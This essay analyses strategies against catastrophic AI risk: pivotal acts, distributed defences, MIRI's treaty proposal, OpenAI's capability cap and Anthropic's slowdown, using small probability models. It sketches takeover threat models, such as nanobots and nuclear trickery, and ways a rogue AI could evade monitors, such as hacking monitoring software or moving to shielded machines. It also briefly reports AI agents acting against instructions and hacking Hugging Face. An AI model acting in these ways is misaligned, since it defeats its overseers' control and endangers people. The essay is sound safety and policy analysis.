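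AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis without taking over the world, the opposite order from humans. But the order depends on what people try to do as well as on what they are good at. As someone pointed out to Ngo, humans may not have proved the hypothesis before taking over the world simply because they weren't very interested in it. Developers have put enormous effort into making AI good at mathematics and none into having it take over, so we can't tell from its record how close it is to being able to.

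Ngo also accepts that his argument eventually fails, because a sufficiently general AI could easily take over even if taking over were its weakest skill. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether AI reaches that point before or after it can perform a pivotal act.

MIRI argues in *The Problem* that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. It points out that the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also expects weak AI to have an odd mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills. That partly supports Ngo, because a weak pivotal act would need an AI with such a mixture, provided it was superhuman at the skills the act required.

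Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but has no way to disempower humanity. Unlike passive safety, this takes into account the defences that people build, so an AI in the sweet spot might be safe only because it can't get loose. People can widen the sweet spot by improving those defences, and AI can help.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only AI that is safe because it is weak. He would say that developers who depend on outside defences have already given up passive safety. Carlsmith doubts that people will be able to use the sweet spot for long, if at all, and calls it a much scarier place to be than any earlier stage.

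It is also unclear whether AI in the sweet spot could protect the world. Kulveit wants to keep a world in which no single AI can ever kill everyone. A commenter replied that people would need to build a series of defences before an AI that had escaped control could launch the attacks they guard against. These would have to cover nanobots, nuclear war caused by trickery or hacking, plagues, attacks on the power grid, ecological collapse, stolen military hardware and information warfare. People could probably survive the failure of any one of these defences except the one against nanobots.

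Suppose each of the seven works with probability $p$, independently of the others, and people can survive one failure among the six that don't involve nanobots. The chance of survival is

$$p\left[p^6 + 6(1-p)p^5\right].$$

This is about 80% if each defence has a 90% chance of working and 29% if each has a 70% chance. Real defences aren't independent, since many of them would rely on the same AI tools and governments. Teams of humans and AI would also have to obey laws and overcome distrust, which wouldn't hinder an escaped AI. For example, an army might refuse to let an AI inspect the computers that control its nuclear weapons, even if that was the best way to find their weaknesses.

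### What the failed search proves

Yudkowsky adds that people have looked for weak pivotal acts and found none. How much this proves depends on how likely they were to find one. Let $p$ now be the probability, before the search, that such an act exists, and $f$ the chance that the search would have found it if it did. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is

$$\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)}.$$

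If someone starts with a 0.3 probability that a safe and sufficient task exists, and a search had a 50% chance of finding such a task if there was one, failure lowers the probability to $0.15/0.85$, or about 0.18. If the search had a 10% chance, the probability falls only slightly, to $0.27/0.97$, or about 0.28.

| Probability before the search | After a search with a 10% chance of success | After a 50% chance | After a 90% chance |
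|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

If someone starts with a 0.3 probability that a safe and sufficient task exists, a failed search should lower it below 0.05 only if the search had at least about an 88% chance of finding such a task if one existed. Yudkowsky gives no estimate of this chance. He doesn't say how many people searched, how long they spent or which ideas they ruled out.

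There is little public evidence of the search. LessWrong's page of posts on *Pivotal Acts* includes a 2022 post about using mathematical AIs, which drew four comments, and a June 2025 post that drew none. These discussions among volunteers don't provide a systematic list of candidate tasks with reasons for rejecting each one.

Adding people to a search makes it more thorough only if they think differently. If a suitable act existed, ten people who each had an independent 10% chance of finding it would have a 65% chance between them. Their failure would lower a 0.3 probability that such an act exists to about 0.13. If they all shared the same assumptions, they might have little more than a 10% chance together. Many of the people who discussed pivotal acts learned the idea from Yudkowsky, so they probably shared many of his assumptions.

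Someone who found a weak act might also have kept quiet. Yudkowsky hasn't published the act he considers easier than melting GPUs, and someone with a weak act might have similar reasons for secrecy. Suppose that, if a weak act exists, searchers had a 50% chance of finding it and a 40% chance of publishing it once found. Outsiders would then have had a 20% chance of hearing about it, and hearing nothing would lower a 0.3 probability that one exists to 0.26.

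The atmosphere on LessWrong may have discouraged people from posting other ideas. In the weeks after *AGI Ruin* appeared, several members wrote that people were withholding proposals and objections because they expected condescending replies. One had written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky but decided not to publish it, partly for fear of looking like a self-important newcomer. Yudkowsky answered that people who think they have solutions should speak up.

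The search was also mostly for single acts by an AI that nobody had yet seen. People looking before 2022 didn't know that AI would become so good at mathematics and programming so early, so they may have struggled to recognise useful ideas. Carlsmith thinks the world might become safe through a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", meaning many improvements by many different people. One critic of the approach challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. If decisive single acts are that rare, failing to find one is weak evidence about what many smaller acts could do together.

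Some evidence also supports Yudkowsky. The DeepMind respondents who disputed his argument were specialists with good reason to want a counterexample. They suggested stronger restrictions, better regulation and using limited AI to help people cooperate, but none of them described a specific act in enough detail for others to judge whether it would work. They were only commenting on a list, though, so this wasn't a thorough search. If a safe and sufficient task exists, the chance that all the public efforts so far would have found it seems nearer 10% than 50%. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence that there is no such task, and Yudkowsky's confidence has to rest mainly on his argument about power, which is much stronger for acts of force than for acts that rivals would accept.

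## Choosing a course when no candidate has been found

People who think AI could kill everyone, but know of no task that would safely prevent it, still have to decide what to do. Waiting for a better candidate is also a choice, because developers keep working in the meantime. Some people would divide the work of prevention among many institutions, so that no single AI has to do it. Others want governments to halt AI development by treaty, and the largest AI companies have begun to propose limits for their whole industry. Any of these courses is enough only if it keeps every actor from causing an AI catastrophe until the safety work is done.

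### Spreading the job over many institutions

Andrew Critch thinks planning a decisive act does harm even if nobody carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he imagines an institution that intends to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He counts as force even methods that injure no one, such as wiping competitors' data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or threatening them until they close.

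Such a project would have to hire people willing to act against the rest of the world. Critch expects other institutions to avoid working with it. He also expects the staff to distrust one another, since people come and go and nobody can be sure a new colleague supports the plan. If the team obtained a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them, which would make them rash.

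Rivals would react long before that. People who left the project would know its plans, and other companies would learn that it was prepared to invade their property. Critch predicts that these companies would fear for their physical safety, race harder to build AGI first and take more risks.

A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Let $p$ be the chance that the project ever gets to perform its act, $R$ the reduction in the risk of catastrophe if it does, and $\Delta$ the extra risk from frightened rivals if it doesn't. The intention does more good than harm only if

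$$pR > (1-p)\Delta.$$

Suppose the project has a 5% chance of getting that far and would then cut the risk by 60 percentage points. The average gain is three points, but it disappears if frightened rivals add more than about 3.2 points to the risk in the other 95% of cases. A project with little chance of success therefore needs to be very sure that its plans aren't frightening rivals.

Critch offers predictions here but no cases. One of his readers gave a reason to expect that rivals would have plenty of time to become frightened. In this reader's experience building hardware and software, thinking of a solution was less than 1% of the work. An AGI that had designed nanobots would still need a factory, with custom machines and parts that take months to arrive, and competitors would notice. The reader also pointed to Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers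 knew exactly which equipment they were attacking, but it destroyed only perhaps 10% of the centrifuges, and a pivotal act has to stop nearly every rival. Self-replicating nanosystems might need much less construction, but a plan that relied on ordinary sabotage or manufacturing would be hard to hide.

Critch thinks humanity should have the ability to destroy hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet. He objects only to AGI companies planning to build that ability. He also thinks a company has an alternative to acting alone. On the way to AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help to regulate AI.

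In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch gives an "AI immune system" as an example of what many institutions might achieve together. The whole internet would become far more secure, and a network of devices would emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. If one company imposed this on the world, it would be performing a pivotal act. Critch would call it a pivotal process if different companies and states designed the devices, built them and installed them in their own territory. He considers such a process safer, partly because the world would change piece by piece.

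The immune system is hard to assess as a candidate because Critch deliberately left open whether it would be enough. His readers objected that people can't watch that many computers, so software would have to do most of the monitoring. Software complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI is probably complicated enough for the AI to hack. They also noted that an AI could move to shielded machines before anyone raised the alarm.

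False alarms are another problem. If the network checked 100,000 data centres once a day and was wrong once in every million checks, it would still disable about three data centres a month by mistake. One reader thought the device would in practice be a missile with a small warhead, and asked what would happen if the suspected AI was in China or Russia and the network belonged to the United States.

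Critics also doubted that governments would cooperate. One called the emergency capability obviously impossible in real life and challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, which ought to be vastly easier. Such research alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous, and there is no worldwide ban on it. Another critic said that people who discuss pivotal acts usually assume most organisations aren't worried about extinction, and that in such a world "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan."

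A third complaint was that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that this was harder than getting every major government to act. Critch answered that his critics kept judging the act while ignoring the effects of intending it beforehand. That is a fair point about the harm of planning a unilateral act, but it doesn't make cooperation more likely to succeed. A project could drop its hostile plans and still have nothing to replace them with.

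One reader suggested thinking of technical and political ability as substitutes. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who ruled the world would need no special technology. Every realistic plan needs some of each, and a plan with less of one needs more of the other. Critch liked this framing. On this view, failing to find a safe AI task is a reason to look for more political ability.

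### Halting AI by treaty

MIRI began a new programme of technical research in 2017, but by the end of 2020 its leaders thought the programme had largely failed. They spent the next two years looking for something more promising. In 2023 MIRI changed its priorities, and it explained the change early in 2024. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. Its second priority was explaining the danger to the public, and research was likely to rank below both.

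One reason MIRI gave was that it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The other was that politicians and the public had been surprisingly willing to listen. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum in 2023 by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was.

MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Until recently, it had put more hope in using an aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than in a treaty. It had since become less hopeful about the AI plan and slightly more hopeful about a treaty.

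Some people close to MIRI disagreed with the change. One of its researchers thought the organisation was better suited to research and should work on safety standards that regulators could use. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and discourage people from doing technical work.

At least one person who used to defend AI-enabled pivotal acts on LessWrong also no longer considers them the best path. They had usually pictured an aligned AGI helping to emulate human brains, without touching anybody's property. They now think alignment is too hard for humanity to rely on, and favour both international bans on dangerous technology and research that might one day help people handle it.

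A critic who compared a pivotal act to a coup wanted people to seek agreement first and consider less consensual options only if that failed. The former defender replied by asking how anyone would know that it had failed, since by then it might be too late to try anything else.

The earlier toy model of total risk shows how much depends on that question. In the model, $s$ is the chance that an act is sufficient and $r$ the chance that rivals cause a catastrophe if it isn't. A treaty needs no new AI, so the only risk left is

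$$(1-s)\,r.$$

With $r = 0.8$, the best AI task in that example had a total risk of 0.296, most of it from the AI itself. Pursuing a treaty instead of this task would lower the risk only if the treaty had more than a 63% chance of being sufficient, and few people would give it that. But if there were still enough time to attempt the AI task after negotiations failed, the total risk would be $(1-s) \times 0.296$. Even a treaty with a 10% chance of being sufficient would then lower the risk to about 0.27.

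This favours trying for a treaty first, unless the talks use up the available time. But by Critch's argument, keeping the AI task in reserve could lower the treaty's chance of success, because a government would have little reason to trust the talks if it knew the other side was preparing an AI to disable its data centres.

MIRI's researchers have since described what such an agreement might contain. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computation anyone could use to train an AI. Since the parties wouldn't trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The agreement would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

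The ban on research is necessary because a limit on computation weakens with time. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. Suppose that when countries sign, a dangerous AI would need $M$ times as much computation as the treaty allows, and that better algorithms halve this requirement every $\tau$ years. The limit then works for

$$\tau \log_2 M$$

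years. If $M$ is 1,000 and the requirement halves every year, that is about ten years. If the ban on research slows the halving to once every three years, it is about thirty. Governments could also lower the limit as algorithms improved, but they would eventually be restricting the computers that people use for ordinary work.

The treaty would also have to come into force before anyone published the weights of a dangerous model, since nobody could recall them.

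The agreement then has to last. If it has a 3% chance of collapsing in any given year, it has about an 86% chance of surviving for five years and about a 51% chance of surviving for 22 years, the delay that the slowest form of human enhancement would need on the earlier assumptions. The longer period matters because Yudkowsky doesn't expect people at their present level of intelligence to solve alignment during the pause. His message to humanity is "back off and augment", by which he means halting AI and making people more intelligent before anyone tries again.

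Enhancement would give the treaty a clearer end point. MIRI would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but regulators would find it hard to tell when developers could safely continue. They could tell much more easily whether a treatment had made people more capable. Nate Soares has therefore suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on enhancement or brain emulation.

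Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he should stop at "back off", which is easier to understand and sounds less like science fiction. Another argued that anyone afraid to trust a machine nobody fully understands should also fear people with an IQ above 300. The usual answer is that people already care about one another to some extent, and probably still would unless doctors changed their brains drastically. Modest enhancement is therefore safer, but modestly enhanced people might not be clever enough to finish the job quickly.

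A treaty could be enough, and it could last as long as governments kept enforcing it, but no government has to sign. For countries that can't agree on a ban, MIRI's second choice is an "off switch", the laws and equipment they would need to shut down dangerous projects at short notice. An off switch wouldn't stop any project until governments decided to use it, but it would save time after a frightening accident, when they might be much more willing to act.

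### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold.

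Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be "vastly beyond our understanding" and therefore beyond human control. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, although they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

A big advantage of a cap on ability over a delay is that it doesn't run out on a fixed date. It would protect people for as long as everyone obeyed it, provided the cap was below the level at which an unaligned AI could kill everyone. The proposal to let the cap rise with human ability partly resembles "back off and augment", though Yudkowsky wants the augmentation to come first.

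The hard part is deciding where to set the cap, because AI abilities are so uneven that a single comparison with people means little. Claude, for example, is already superhuman at making AI training code run faster, but much weaker at choosing research goals. If the cap applied to each ability separately, developers would already have exceeded it for that kind of programming. If it applied to the average, an AI could stay below it while being superhuman at biology or hacking. A cap on each model also wouldn't limit how many copies could work together.

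Nobody can yet say with confidence when safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgments about which models to block. He still wants governments to have the power to block them, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without first agreeing on what is safe.

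OpenAI accepts that it can't do this alone. In a separate policy statement, it promised to work with other leading companies on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to press for international standards that cover when development should slow or stop. It has also called for an international organisation able to coordinate a slowdown. In the same document, OpenAI says it may have AI doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. If that research improves capabilities faster than safety, the company will reach its own thresholds with less time to prepare.

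The cap is still only a proposal for other people to agree to. It doesn't bind the Chinese companies or the developers of open-weight models, who are only months behind the leading American companies, so even if the American companies complied fully, the cap would protect people for less than a year.

### Slowing the whole industry

Dario Amodei would limit the speed of AI progress rather than its final level. His company, Anthropic, had been moving towards this position for months. In June 2026, it called on the major AI companies to slow down or temporarily pause work on frontier models, because AI might be able to design its own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

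Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused training after their agents had acted against instructions in the real world. Fortune (2026) quotes a well-known commentator on AI who welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time companies would slow down before losing control of anything.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In a commentary, Downes (2026) traces the essay to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei, Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed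 back.

On the day OpenAI proposed its cap, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside each company, and his 60- to 90-day wait before companies use a new model for AI research. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait.

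The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would buy. Its figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty around them.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

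At this rate, each day that Anthropic delays pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by one to two hours. The effect is so small because the company's researchers can keep improving the methods they will use in the large run while it waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even double its estimate would be less than a week. The waiting periods cause a longer delay because they slow the research itself.

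These delays are short compared with the time safety work might take. Suppose that at today's pace the leader will have dangerous AI in two years and its closest rival six months later, and that researchers can begin five years of safety work now. They have 2.5 years before the rival catches up, half of what they need. Halving the speed of the entire industry would give them just enough time, if the leader also kept its own dangerous AI from doing harm. The 60- to 90-day wait would add perhaps five months to the 2.5 years. If some of the safety work has to wait for nearly dangerous models, as many company researchers believe, starting early helps less.

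It also matters who slows down, because everyone gains time if every company waits, while a leader that waits alone loses part of its lead. Downes's commentary quotes Anthropic as having said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. The six-week delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, so it barely reduces the company's lead and does little good by itself.

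Amodei argues for acting first because he expects other companies to copy. He says that when job candidates tell a rival they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, the rival becomes much more interested in the practice. Acting first could well work for precautions that attract staff or customers. It is less likely to work for a long delay, because a company that refuses to join gains market share for as long as the others wait.

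Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Amodei has compared independent evaluators to bank regulators. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's later proposal partly answers this objection, since it would let the government block a model's training or its release.

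National laws would not solve the problem of China. Amodei wants the two countries to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports, and he has welcomed a hotline for reporting incidents to each other. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely.

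Lifland would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) also urges governments to act without waiting for another warning. If China refused to slow down and was determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. This fallback would gain only the time allowed by the American lead and any delay the United States could impose on China, and Lifland thinks the safety work needs many years.
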